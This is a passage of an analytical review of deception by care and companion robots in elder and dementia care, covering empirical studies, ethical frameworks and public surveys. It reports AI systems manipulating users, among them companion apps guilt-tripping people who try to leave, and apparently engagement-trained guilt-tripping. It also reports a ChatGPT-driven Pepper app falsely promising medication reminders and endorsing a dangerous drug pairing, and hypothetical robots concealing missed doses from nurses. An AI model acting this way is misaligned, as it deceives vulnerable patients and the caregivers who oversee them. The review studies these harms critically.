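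The robot had a plain version, which spoke neutrally, and an emotive version, which matched its manner to the subject. The emotive version raised its chin and spoke faster and in a higher voice about something happy, and lowered its head and spoke more slowly about something sad. Ten participants had four sessions with each version, in varying order, and four met only the plain version. These 14 people were aged 61 to 90. The researchers had excluded two others because of low scores on a cognitive test, and a third could not finish.

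Because people can't easily report that they are being deceived, the researchers looked for indirect signs, such as participants rating the emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, and found few. The group that met both versions saw the robot as more of a social presence than the group that met only the plain one, but the difference was barely statistically significant. When the ten people in the first group rated the two versions separately, their ratings didn't differ significantly on any measure. The comparison group had only four people, so the difference between groups may have been due more to who was in them than to the robot's head movements.

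Attachment was mostly low or medium and did not grow significantly over the four weeks, though the researchers had expected it to. Two people were highly attached at the first measurement, after the fourth session, and stayed that way. Both had met the emotive robot, which would happen by chance about half the time because ten of the 14 participants had met it.

More worryingly, the two highly attached people trusted the robot more, giving it an average trust score of 3.75 out of 5, against 2.75 for the five people with low attachment. The difference was significant, but it rests on very few people and can't show whether attachment or trust came first. If attachment does raise trust, the patients fondest of a robot would be the most likely to follow its advice, whether or not the advice is good.

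At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had practised it. Three people said yes, including the two who were most attached to Pepper. All three thought the deception acceptable, because otherwise the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the other 11 said that Pepper was a machine and they had taken it for one. These answers fit Damiano and Dumouchel's account better than Sparrow's, at least for these participants.

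This offers little reassurance about care robots, since nobody in the study was in the position of the woman with the tablet. Each person spent at most about an hour in total with Pepper, whereas participants in the Washington pilot engaged with ElliQ sixty times a day. Thirteen of the 14 Pepper participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely. The researchers deliberately kept the robot's emotional display mild, and it never asked anyone to do anything for its sake.

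### Four conditions for a permissible deception

If some deception by care robots is acceptable, there should be rules for it. In 2015, Andreas Matthias proposed four conditions for such deception in health care. As Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) summarise them in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, a robot's lies should always be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent. Each condition can be applied to option (c), the robot's claim that it will be upset.

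The claim meets the first condition, *best interests*, only if the tablet is good for this particular woman. The robot can't assume that it is, because it hasn't asked her why she skips it.

*Autonomy* is the most demanding condition, because the lie has to increase her control over her life, not just preserve it. A little guilt might do this if she has decided to take the tablet but can't make herself get up and fetch it, but not if she has decided against taking it. The lie therefore fails this condition unless the robot has good evidence that she wants the push, such as a request she hasn't withdrawn.

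It is hard to judge from one evening whether the line *leads to harm*. The patient might feel briefly guilty and forget about it. After a hundred evenings, she might dread disappointing the robot, or keep quiet about her side effects because complaining seems ungrateful. A designer who runs only short trials would miss most of this harm.

*Transparency* is the odd condition, since a transparent deception sounds like a contradiction. The magic show suggests how a deception could be transparent. The patient knows that the robot performs emotions, even if she isn't thinking about it at the time. A robot fails this condition if it says it will be upset to someone who has never been told that it can't be.

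In the ordinary case, (c) fails Matthias's conditions of transparency and autonomy, and it is doubtful whether it meets the other two. It could come closer to meeting them with a patient who asked for emotional encouragement, understands that the emotion is an act, and has talked to her doctor about the tablet. That patient is also much less deceived, and the conditions should probably be easier to meet when there is less deception. Cox and colleagues point out that the conditions don't address the specific techniques a robot might use in dementia care, where a patient may be unable to keep in mind that the emotion is an act.

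### Four levels of humanlike pretence

Babel and colleagues offer designers something like a scale, which sorts machines by how human they present themselves as being, regardless of what users believe. The framework is a first draft meant to start a discussion.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, deliveries, search and rescue |
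| 1: transparent | Humanlike features, but it keeps reminding people that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | The standard for most uses |
| 2: implicit | Aims of its own, without saying that it has feelings or correcting people who think so | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Only with a strong reason, such as healthier habits or better learning |
| 3: explicit | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | "I'll be very upset if you don't" | Rare cases where it is absolutely necessary, meaning life or death |

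One sentence can move a machine up or down the scale. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes from Level 0 to Level 3. If it adds that it is joking and can't love things, it drops to Level 1.

The two examples at Level 3 are the medication line and a machine telling someone on the verge of suicide, "I will miss you if you die." Babel and colleagues expect designers to justify why deception is needed at all for the chemotherapy patient they had in mind, even if the patient consents or the deception only lasts until a human arrives.

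By these standards, the robot shouldn't use the line to persuade a patient to take an evening blood pressure tablet. High blood pressure can kill, but missing one tablet is rarely an emergency, and the nurse can ring in the morning. If the robot used the line every evening, it would no longer be a stopgap.

The boundary between the upper levels is less clear than it looks in the table. A robot that says "I believe in you" is claiming to have a mental state, yet the phrase is at Level 2. In the Bristol wrist experiment, the robot said that it was pleased to meet people and looking forward to working with them. Read literally, those are claims of emotion, which would put an ordinary greeting at the level meant for saving lives. Hyodol belongs there more clearly, because it tells its owner that it loves her and has waited for her all day. If the framework is right, a toy-like doll already on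 sale is making claims that only an emergency could justify. Either the doll is badly designed, or the top level is too strict about robots that express affection without asking for anything in return.

It would help to separate what the robot claims to feel from how it uses that claim. "I'm pleased to see you" and "I'll be very upset if you don't" both claim an emotion, but only the second ties the emotion to a medical decision and makes the patient responsible for that emotion.

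Babel and colleagues require explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level. The robot should get this consent by talking with the person about who has a stake in the arrangement, what the aims are, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, with examples so that the person understands what she is agreeing to.

This is a good description of consent, but it is difficult to reconcile with Level 3. It is hard to see how a robot could have both the woman's informed agreement and her sincere belief in its feelings. To be properly informed, she has to learn that the robot will sometimes say it is upset and that it cannot be upset. Suppose she agrees and hears the line a month later. If it no longer moves her, there was no point in saying it. If it still does, it works more like a pep talk she has requested than through a false belief, unless she has forgotten the conversation.

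At Level 1, the robot keeps admitting to being a machine, and Babel and colleagues acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether such a robot can be an effective tutor or companion.

### Abilities the robot doesn't have

A robot can also give a false impression of what it can do. Danaher's emphasis on behaviour works well for abilities because anyone can wait two hours and see whether the robot gives the reminder it promised, whereas nobody can look inside it for sadness.

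Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a robot that made such promises but couldn't keep them. They first asked several versions of ChatGPT to remind them to take their pills. Every version declined in English, but the models agreed in German, even though they had no way of sending reminders. Spot checks in French, Spanish and Mandarin gave results similar to those in German.

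The researchers then bought a commercial app for elderly care and ran it on a Pepper robot. The app offered exercises, games and a conversation mode that passed people's words to ChatGPT. Its marketing promised that it would "relieve nursing staff in their everyday work". It had no medication reminder. Four testers spoke to it in German, in three ways:

- They asked directly for a reminder, in five different wordings. In all 154 completed conversations, the robot said it could do this and confirmed a reminder for two hours later.
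- They started with a neutral question such as "Who are you?" and followed up on whatever the robot offered. It confirmed a reminder in all 28 completed conversations, and in 26 of them it brought up medication itself.
- They talked freely, playing a care home resident who was exploring what the robot could do. It confirmed a medication reminder in 28 of 36 completed conversations.

In those last 28 conversations, the robot also agreed to remind the resident to take ibuprofen with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two drugs are known to interact dangerously.

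A false promise of a reminder is more dangerous than no reminder at all. A patient whose robot says it can't give reminders will keep using her alarm clock, or her daughter will keep phoning at eight. If the robot says "Sure, I will remind you in two hours", she may drop these arrangements. Care home staff may also stop their own reminders, especially if they bought the robot to save time. When the tablet is due, no reminder comes, and the patients who most need one are the least likely to notice that it's missing.

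This robot falsely claimed it could give a reminder, which care robots often can do and a conventional program could easily have done. It wasn't trying to persuade anyone to take anything. Presumably nobody at the company wanted it to make the claim, which supports the Sharkeys' view that deception doesn't need an intention. The case is hard to reconcile with Danaher's definition, which requires the false signal to serve an ulterior end, because it is unclear what end a reminder that never comes would serve. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide nevertheless classify it as superficial state deception in Danaher's sense.

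The models in these tests are more than two years old, and newer ones may well decline such requests or have a working reminder. Checking for such errors may remain difficult, however. Someone who tested the underlying models only in English would have judged them safe. The German error disappeared from the paid version of ChatGPT within a few days, then returned in some accounts when OpenAI introduced a memory function.

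Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* reports research in which people were fairly tolerant of a robot that lied to spare someone pain, but disapproved of one that lied about its capabilities. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on informed consent to social robots, gives a reason to disapprove: people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much and so make worse decisions.

A robot that seems to care may also seem competent. In the conversations that began with "Who are you?", Pepper always introduced itself as friendly and supportive before promising reminders. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide suggest that this self-description may encourage people to rely on the robot as they would on a caregiver. According to the review of robotic coaching, users of a medical chatbot may also think that a real physician reads what they write. If the woman believes something similar about her robot,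 she may tell it that the tablets make her dizzy and assume that her doctor now knows.

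## Lies and lifelike robots in dementia care

Option (d), falsely telling the woman that her daughter was coming to check, looked the worst of the robot's options for the evening tablet. Lies like this are common in dementia care. *Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, gives many examples from care workers in Swedish nursing homes. Staff had got residents into the shower by saying that visitors would arrive soon, or had bent the truth to get them to take their medicine.

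A therapeutic lie is a lie someone tells a patient, usually one with dementia, for the patient's benefit. If such lies can be justified and the woman develops dementia, the robot's story about the daughter might become acceptable.

### Lies that human caregivers tell

Cox and colleagues explain that in early dementia, caregivers are usually advised to keep people in touch with reality, for instance by mentioning the date and their relatives' names. Later on, this may only upset them. A typical therapeutic lie answers a question about someone who has died. If a patient asks where her dead mother is, the caregiver might say that her mother will come tomorrow.

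Most care workers seem to lie to people with dementia at least occasionally. Redmalm and colleagues cite a British study in which 93.3% of nursing home staff saw advantages in lying to people with dementia, and only 1.8% said they never did it. In an Italian study, about one in ten nurses claimed never to lie to these patients. These figures depend on what people count as a lie, and many care workers prefer to say they are "following" the resident.

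Official advice varies. Swedish guidelines are strict about telling patients the truth about what a robot is. The British Newcastle model allows caregivers to lie sparingly and only in the patient's interest. It distinguishes these lies from ones that merely make people easier to manage, but that distinction is hard to maintain on a busy ward. Cox and colleagues list saving time on explanations among the uses of therapeutic lies, which sounds more like a benefit to staff than to patients. They also describe a study of Norwegian nursing homes that classed white lies as "informal restraint", along with threats and offers.

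The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (2021) takes a middle position in *A Tangled Web*. She accepts that benevolent deception can be justified, but argues that caregivers often have more respectful and less risky ways to help. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) summarise her ranking of caregivers' options in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*. Distraction and redirection are at the mild end, along with small distortions that fit what the person already believes, such as not correcting a resident who takes a caregiver for an office assistant. Deceptive claims and outright lies are at the other end, and Dresser allows these only as a last resort, to protect the person from physical or psychological harm.

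Nordgren's list of methods for overcoming a refusal covers every kind of pressure, while Dresser ranks only departures from the truth. If the woman asks when her daughter is coming, the robot could ask what the two of them like to do together. But if the robot brings up a visit that isn't happening to get her to swallow a tablet, it is telling an outright lie. Such a lie should be a last resort, and one missed tablet hardly calls for it.

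Some philosophers defend lying more strongly. In *Ethical Deception?*, Carter argues that respect for people with dementia sometimes requires caregivers to withhold the truth, and in limited circumstances to lie. On this view, the usual duty of truthfulness was developed with people without cognitive impairments in mind. In *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, Carter (2021) tests the argument on hard cases of each kind. Redmalm and colleagues cite another defence, which holds that because dementia is progressive, the test should be what the person would have chosen while she could still make the decision.

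Byers (2021) argues in *Truthfulness and Deceit in Dementia Care* that regarding someone truthfully is a morally significant human bond. If so, a lie can damage the bond between two people even when it comforts one of them and nobody finds out. *Caring by Lying* also starts from relationships but is more permissive. It offers a qualified defence of deception in informal caregiving, assuming that the caregiver and the person with dementia share a relationship.

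### What changes when a robot tells the lie

It is hard to defend a robot's lie by appealing to a shared relationship. A husband who tells his wife that he is going shopping, because she gets upset whenever he says goodbye, is drawing on decades of marriage. A robot has no such history with the patient. At most it could pass on a lie that someone close to her had chosen for her.

A care robot would also have to judge when to lie. Care workers told Redmalm and colleagues that residents have good days and bad days, and that an experienced worker can tell when it is a good day for the truth. Cox and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably tell when, and with whom, deception is appropriate. If it misjudged, it might insult a lucid resident by lying, or distress a frightened widow further by telling her that her husband is dead.

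Therapeutic lies also stop working over time, so caregivers have to think of new ones. A robot running on a language model could easily invent them, but nobody who knows the patient would have approved what it says. A robot with a fixed script could tell the same story every night without mistakes, but the story would stop being believable as soon as a visiting daughter contradicted it. Swedish staff deal with such contradictions by agreeing on a story among themselves, which is difficult with a machine that makes up its own.

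An ill-judged lie can also affect more people when robots tell it. A care worker's lie upsets one resident, or perhaps one ward, but if a company decides that its robots should tell widows their husbands will be home soon, every widow who has one will hear it, including those who would have coped with the truth.

One advantage of the robot is that it doesn't get tired, so it can answer the same question for the fortieth time without lying to end the conversation. Cox and colleagues argue that lies caused by understaffing would be harder to defend coming from a robot, since robots are supposed to relieve the shortage. Another advantage is that the robot probably keeps a record. A nurse's white lie leaves no trace, but a robot's log would let someone count its lies and check whether they cluster around medication time. Cox and colleagues note that such records could also expose the company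 to lawsuits. A separate problem is that the patient may not know about the recording.

### The cat that is waiting

For now, most robots that people with dementia meet can't lie, because they can't talk. They are mostly furry animals, and people speak for them. The Joy for All cat, which costs little more than 100 euros, meows, purrs and rolls onto its back. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, caregivers got people out of bed in the morning by telling them that the cat "is waiting for you". The review lists these caregivers as informal ones, such as relatives, rather than staff.

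Other people in the reviewed studies used similar lines. One asked a care home resident to keep an eye on the dog, which was also a robot. In a Japanese study, staff carried in a baby robot called Hiro, treated it like a human infant and asked residents to mind it while the staff helped someone else.

This also happens in routine care. Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Seven of them had used robot pets with residents, and some described using the pets to motivate people to get up or take their medication. These interviewees were mostly untroubled if residents thought the animal was real. One asks residents whether the "little kitten" is all right in its basket.

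When the caregiver says that the robot cat is waiting, she is the main deceiver, because she knows it isn't and says it to get someone out of bed. The cat has no such aim and would meow the same way whether or not anyone got up. But she also relies on the manufacturer, who made the cat lifelike, and on whoever bought it for that reason. If the person already believes the cat is alive because it purrs, the caregiver didn't create that false belief, but she is using it.

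A talking robot doesn't need a caregiver to speak for it. Hyodol's line about waiting all day came from the company. If a company linked a line like that to a medication schedule, it would take over the caregiver's role without ever having met the patient.

Getting up to see a cat is harmless enough, and much nicer than getting up because a nurse says so. The caregiver might achieve the same thing without claiming that the cat is waiting, by saying "Your cat's in the living room, shall we go and see it?" But a false belief that helps in the morning can cause trouble later. One of Koh and colleagues' interviewees described a resident who couldn't walk safely on her own but kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat, and became irritated when staff stopped her.

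### What people with dementia say to the robots

Wang and colleagues tried to find out which features of a robot deceive people with dementia, and how anyone could tell. They searched six databases for papers from the previous ten years, which left 688 after they removed duplicates. They kept 26 that described how people with dementia responded to a physical robot and that passed a quality check. These studies covered 558 people and 21 robots. The researchers then sorted the words and behaviour in the studies into six patterns:

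- People saw the robots as living bodies. One said "dead, poor old sod" of a robot dog that moved but didn't respond to people, and another thought a cat must be injured because it felt hard.
- They gave the robots an age or a sex. Someone said of Pepper that "he must be eleven or twelve years old".
- They saw minds at work. When one person thought a Furby toy was laughing because of a tickle, another replied, "Oh, I thought he was laughing at your face!"
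- They gave the robots roles, such as pet or child. One woman took books from her shelf and discussed literature with a remote-controlled robot as if it were her student.
- They looked after the robots. Several wanted to feed the cat, and some became distressed when it meowed and they couldn't give it what it seemed to want.
- They changed their minds about what the robots were, sometimes within a sentence. A man petting Paro, a robot seal, remarked, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

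Much of this doesn't prove that anybody was deceived. People without dementia also talk to robots and feel sorry for them. One person said of a robot cat, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy, which is much stronger evidence of a false belief.

The review can't establish which features are responsible, because a robot cat has fur, purrs and rolls over all at once, and none of the studies changed one feature at a time. Only seven of the 26 studies reported how the robot was introduced. Four of the seven called it a robot, two left the question open and one presented it as a baby. If caregivers then say that the seal likes someone, the resulting belief may come more from what they said than from the seal's eyes. No study reported telling participants afterwards what the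 robot was. Most of the evidence also comes from what caregivers and researchers noticed, rather than what people with dementia said they believed.

Redmalm and colleagues observed a Swedish resident who praised her robot cat for being so calm and never making a fuss, though staff had permanently switched it off. She still kept a bowl of water and some cat food for it, so whatever she believed about the cat can't have depended on its purring or moving.

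Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem begins when a person has a quick, intuitive impression that the robot is alive and slower reflection doesn't correct it. A person who knowingly plays along is not deceived in this sense. The distinction is sensible, but the studies they reviewed didn't test it, and it is hard to apply to someone whose view changes from hour to hour. Wang and colleagues also advise caregivers to go along with a mistaken belief without encouraging it. By that rule, a caregiver may agree that a robot cat is lovely, but shouldn't announce that it is waiting.

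They would allow unconscious deception if the therapeutic benefits far outweighed the ethical risks. The review found many reports of better moods and more conversation, but only nine studies measured such changes, and many of the improvements weren't statistically significant. A caregiver who uses the robot's benefits to justify the lie therefore relies on fairly weak evidence.

### Truth, vagueness and lies on the ward

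Redmalm and colleagues studied the same problem from the caregivers' side. Between 2022 and 2024 they conducted 93 interviews at 13 Swedish nursing homes, about two-thirds of which touched on robots, and observed in eight homes. They found that workers had three ways of dealing with residents who took robot cats and dogs for real animals, and that few workers used only one.

Some told the truth, as the guidelines require. An assistant nurse who introduced new technology to care homes would show a resident the cat, explain that it was a robot and invite them to stroke it. She might have to repeat this several times a day because residents forgot. Another assistant nurse thought repeatedly revealing that the cat was a machine was "cruel", and compared it to sitting in a cinema beside someone who explains all the special effects.

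More often, workers stayed vague and played along. One resident was so attached to her robot dog that taking it away would have caused "chaos". Staff swapped it for an identical one when it needed cleaning, and replaced it twice when it broke. Redmalm and colleagues point out that nobody told her an outright lie. Still, the staff worked hard to sustain a false belief, which is deception even if everything they said was true. The researchers did it too, responding warmly to someone's robot pet and realising only afterwards that they had helped to make it seem real.

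Other workers built up the illusion. They asked whether the cat had eaten, or gently tossed it into a resident's lap so that it seemed to be seeking company. Some robots were given life stories, collars and food bowls. When one woman died, the cat she loved "joined her on her final journey".

Pretending that a toy cat has had its dinner seems kind, and less serious than inventing a visitor to get someone undressed. Still, one care worker had heard from a colleague about a resident who took a robot cat to be alive. The resident stroked it, noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. The resident then looked more closely, realised it was a robot and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The story is second-hand and concerns one person, but it suggests that some residents mind being tricked, even by people who mean well.

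### Which deceptions the public accepts

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge a robot's deception. Each person read one of three stories based on Danaher's three types of robot deception.

| What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Readers who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 93 of 169 |
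| Cleans a holiday home while secretly filming the guest | −74.6 | 117 of 161 |
| Complains to a fellow shop worker that it will be sore tomorrow, though it can't feel anything | −39.3 | 92 of 166 |

On average, people mildly approved of the therapeutic lie, even though more than half of them called it deceptive. Individual ratings varied widely. When asked how they would justify the lie, many said that it spared Maria's feelings or protected her from harm.

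The story also gives the robot few alternatives to lying. The truth may bring back painful memories, Maria will keep asking if the robot ignores her, and calling her doctor every time isn't feasible. The story leaves out the mild end of Dresser's ordering, such as asking Maria how she met her husband. The lie also comforts her without getting her to do anything, so people who approve of it may not approve of lying to make someone take a tablet. Since the three stories differ in many ways besides the type of deception, they can't show that people generally accept one type and reject another.

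Most people who read about Maria named no one besides the robot as a deceiver, while 36 named a programmer or developer. In the filming story, most people named someone besides the robot, usually the owner of the house. A care home that had a robot lie to patients might therefore be blamed less than one whose staff lied, though it would be just as responsible.

People seem much less tolerant of deception when medicine is involved. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, ran three online surveys from Georgia Tech and Penn State, with 86, 82 and 78 usable responses. In one scenario, an instructor could give a 70-year-old false encouragement to keep them going as they learned to sort pills. With a human instructor, 76% of answers were against this. With a robot instructor, 86% were against it when people only read about the scenario, and 77% when they also watched a video.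 The most common reason was that mistakes with pills can be fatal.

Deception in a board game was more acceptable than false praise for badly sorted pills. When people read about a robot letting an older player win, 60% of answers accepted it, compared with 52% among those who saw a video. A few people objected that it insulted the older player. The two cases differ in more than risk, because false praise for badly sorted pills makes the medicine more dangerous. We can't infer from these findings what people would think of a lie that got someone to take the right pill.

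Both studies asked people to judge what a robot should do to somebody else, but *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) asked 825 American adults, with an average age of 64, about themselves. The survey asked how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main caregiver letting them believe that a talking robot was human. About 69% said they would be uncomfortable, including 44% who would be very uncomfortable. Among those aged 65 and over, 73% said they would be uncomfortable. Of the whole sample, 69% also doubted that such a robot would make them less lonely.

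The surveys don't quite show that people approve of lying to Maria but wouldn't want it for themselves, since believing that a robot is human is different from believing that a husband is on his way home. Rosero and colleagues' participants were also much younger, with an average age of 37. Berridge and colleagues' sample was overwhelmingly white and well educated, and some participants wrote that they couldn't predict how they would feel with dementia. Sixteen thought that by then they wouldn't have an opinion or wouldn't care.

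### Approval is not permission

Even unanimous public approval would not mean that Maria had agreed to be deceived. Permission to deceive someone, if it can exist at all, has to come from that person or from someone entitled to decide for her. A survey showing that other people would accept a lie can't show that Maria would have wanted it, any more than a poll in favour of a new blood pressure drug would count as her consent to take it.

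Staff know the resident far better than survey participants do, and their view that she seems happier with the cat is evidence about her welfare. But they also benefit when she is calm, gets up on time and takes her medicine. One of Koh and colleagues' interviewees said that once residents are comfortable, "your work's easier". That isn't sinister, but it is a reason not to let the same people tell the lie, judge whether it worked and decide whether she would mind. Her lack of complaint is also weak evidence that she wouldn't mind, because if she believes the lie, she doesn't know she is being deceived.

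About 31% of respondents to Berridge and colleagues' survey said they would be comfortable with the deception, so the majority's answer doesn't show what any one person would want. Either banning the deception or allowing it for everyone would override some people's wishes.

The obvious remedy is for the woman's daughter or nurse to ask her, while her dementia is still mild, which pretences she would accept. She might be happy for people to treat a robot cat as alive, but furious if a machine invented a visit from her daughter to get her to take a tablet. Her answer wouldn't settle every later decision, because her wishes might change, but it would be better evidence than a stranger's opinion of Maria. Wang and colleagues point out that many people with mild dementia can still describe their own experiences, but researchers and caregivers often overlook what they say.

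## What the robot hides from patients and from caregivers

A patient can say which pretences she would accept only if somebody has told her about them. A robot can also mislead people by leaving things out, and they can't object to omissions they don't know about. In option (e) for the evening tablet, the robot offers such an omission by promising not to tell the nurse about missed doses.

Suppose the woman skips her tablet on Tuesday and the nurse checks on her treatment on Friday. The nurse could fail to find out in four ways:

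- *Lying.* The nurse asks whether the woman took all her tablets, and the robot answers yes.
- *Misleading.* The robot answers that she opened her tablet box every evening. This is true, but on Tuesday she closed it again without taking anything out.
- *Staying silent.* The nurse doesn't ask, and the robot doesn't bring it up.
- *Failing to record.* The robot never stored whether she took the tablet, so it has nothing to report.

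The robot could also answer with something true but beside the point, such as how well she is doing with her stretches. Danaher, drawing on earlier writers, lists this as a form of deception called *paltering*.

Silence is harder to judge, because people leave most things unsaid without deceiving anyone. Silence deceives when the other person is entitled to the information or reasonably relies on receiving it. If a nurse's weekly summary always lists missed doses, she will take a summary that lists none to mean that the patient missed none. If the robot has left some out, the omission is the kind of misleading signal that Danaher's definition of deception requires.

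Not recording something can be harmless, or it can be worse than recording it and not reporting it. A robot with no microphone in the bathroom protects the patient's privacy, and nobody relies on it to hear what happens there. But if a robot stops logging doses on the evenings when the patient refuses them, the gap looks like a run of evenings without refusals. A caregiver who suspects that a robot has withheld something can usually ask for its records, but in this case there would be no record of the refusals.

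### What patients may not know about their robot

Blake (2020) argues in *Regulating Care Robots* that care robots threaten both privacy and confidentiality. In American health care, privacy concerns what others can find out about a patient, and confidentiality concerns what they do with that information. Zora, a knee-high robot in French nursing homes, has sonar, four microphones and two high-resolution cameras. Other robots might have thermal sensors that can detect people through walls, or microphones that pick up a conversation behind a closed door.

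Patients can't tell what a robot can see and hear by looking at it. They know roughly what a nurse can see and hear, so they lower their voices or shut the door, but these precautions don't work against a machine with better hearing. Patients may also forget about the sensors as they get used to having the robot around, even if nobody hides anything. A patient can read about the cameras on a form in January and have stopped thinking about them by June. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* therefore advises asking for consent regularly, reminding people how the technology works and making sure they know where their data will be stored.

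The usual defence of unseen monitoring is that it helps the patient, for example by detecting a fall. *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms* (Draper and Sorell, 2012) defends home monitoring against comparisons with Big Brother partly on the ground that, unlike state surveillance, it exists to benefit the person it monitors. The paper also argues that, in Western countries, monitoring enters people's homes only with their consent. At most the first argument applies to a secret sensor, because the patient has not consented to it. People in the survey of robot deception strongly disapproved of a robot that filmed someone secretly.

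Reports to relatives raise a similar problem even when the patient knows about the sensors. Draper and Sorell imagine an older person with a younger visitor, whom the family suspects of being after money. Families sometimes disapprove of a middle-aged person's relationships too, but nobody thinks this entitles them to decide the matter. If a robot sold as a medication reminder tells a woman's daughter who came to dinner, it passes on something the woman never agreed to share. Blake gives the example of a teenager with cancer whose mother demands the robot's recordings. She is responsible for her son's care, but he may have good reasons for not wanting her to have them.

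A robot can also hide whose decision it is carrying out. In *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a caregiver describes a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her for them. Kubota and colleagues recognize that this could relieve an exhausted caregiver, but worry about the woman's autonomy. Using the robot this way would also leave her arguing with a machine about someone else's rule. The robot could refuse just as firmly and tell her which caregiver had asked it to.

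Sometimes a hidden person operates the robot. This is reasonable in a short laboratory study like the Bristol wrist experiment. But a company might also have staff take over a home robot whenever it gets stuck or can't understand its owner. The owner would then think she was alone with a machine while a stranger watched her through its camera.

The difference matters because people tell robots things they don't tell other people. Blake describes a resident of a nursing home near Paris who told the robot Zora how she had got her bruises, after refusing to tell the staff. Children with cancer told another robot about hopes for the future that they had not shared with adults. Perhaps they found it easier because nobody seemed to be listening. If someone were secretly operating the robot, the patient would unknowingly be telling a person what she had chosen not to tell people. A general warning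 that staff sometimes control the robot wouldn't help her much, because she needs to know when they are doing it.

### What commercial aims can produce

Many businesses would like the information a care robot can collect. Blake mentions insurers who might use it to set prices, employers who want to know about their workers' health, and advertisers. In the United States, the main federal health privacy rules don't protect the data if the family buys the robot from a company the rules don't cover.

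A company could also use this information through the robot itself. Kubota and colleagues borrow the names "Spybot" for a robot that gathers personal information and "Nudgebot" for one that manipulates people. They are especially concerned about *dark patterns*, which are designs that trick people into doing something they don't want to do. In their example, a robot asks a person with dementia to buy a meal kit from a sponsor, and the person starts to read out a credit card number. They also suggest a developer could make a robot difficult to switch off. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied dark patterns in robots, so these are mostly predictions.

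There is better evidence about companion apps, which let people chat with an artificial friend or partner. Unlike care robots, these apps have no body, and most have no health goal. But they talk affectionately to lonely people, and their makers earn more when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

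In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives the app a clear sign that the user is about to leave.

They then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% received a reply that used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), others hinted at something the user would miss, and others used language that suggested holding the user back.

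In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Because people normally do very little in a conversation they have just ended, the increase may amount to only a few messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

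The test recorded only the apps' replies, so it can't show whether anyone at the companies chose these tactics. The apps may have learned them from training that rewarded long conversations, much as a care robot could learn to guilt-trip patients from training that rewarded opened tablet boxes.

The makers of care robots have somewhat different incentives. Because ElliQ is sold as a monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat earns its maker no more money, but frequent engagement may help the company sell the robot to health plans. Makers of care robots can also use health as an excuse for keeping people talking, which most makers of companion apps can't. If a robot asks its owner to stay up and finish a memory quiz, the request is clear, but she can't tell whether its purpose is to help her memory or to improve the company's engagement figures.

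### Whether hiding things is betrayal

Danaher considers hidden state deception, such as recording with a concealed camera, the most worrying kind of robot deception. He thinks robots that people live with need a stricter test than whether the concealment serves a greater good, because hiding things from those people is often a betrayal.

The argument starts from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A thin relation, such as buying something in a shop, has a limited purpose and few obligations beyond the terms of the exchange. Thick relations are those between family and friends, who owe one another loyalty and are bound by shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging. Betrayal destroys these bonds, and it typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

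Danaher then argues that some relations between people and robots are thick. Companies market care robots as companions and give them humanlike behaviour so that people will accept them. A robot that shares someone's days, laughs with her and helps her can become part of her life story. If it secretly collects information for its manufacturer, it betrays her by gaining her trust and then working against her for somebody else. A robot that only makes coffee in a café could have a hidden camera without betraying anyone in this sense, though it might still be doing something wrong.

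This explains why a hidden camera seems worse in a companion robot than on a lamp post. By the same reasoning, Danaher treats the manufacturer as an outsider, because the patient is the one who shares experiences with the robot. On his view, a manufacturer can't justify having the robot deceive the patient by saying that it owes its loyalty to the company.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a robot can have a thick relation with anyone. Margalit suggests in one place that only humans can. Danaher answers with ethical behaviourism, which judges a robot's feelings by its behaviour, so the argument depends on a theory that many people reject. Danaher acknowledges that if all relations with robots are fake, we can't easily explain what is especially bad about a robot's betrayal.

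That seems too pessimistic. The company encouraged the woman to trust its robot as she would a friend, and the company can betray that trust whether or not the robot is capable of friendship. Danaher also mentions *fiduciary* relationships, such as that between a lawyer and a client, which require loyalty but not friendship. He points out that the law recognises only a few of these and would have to extend them to cover robots. But care robots are a natural candidate, because patients already expect a nurse to protect their interests and keep their secrets without being their friend.

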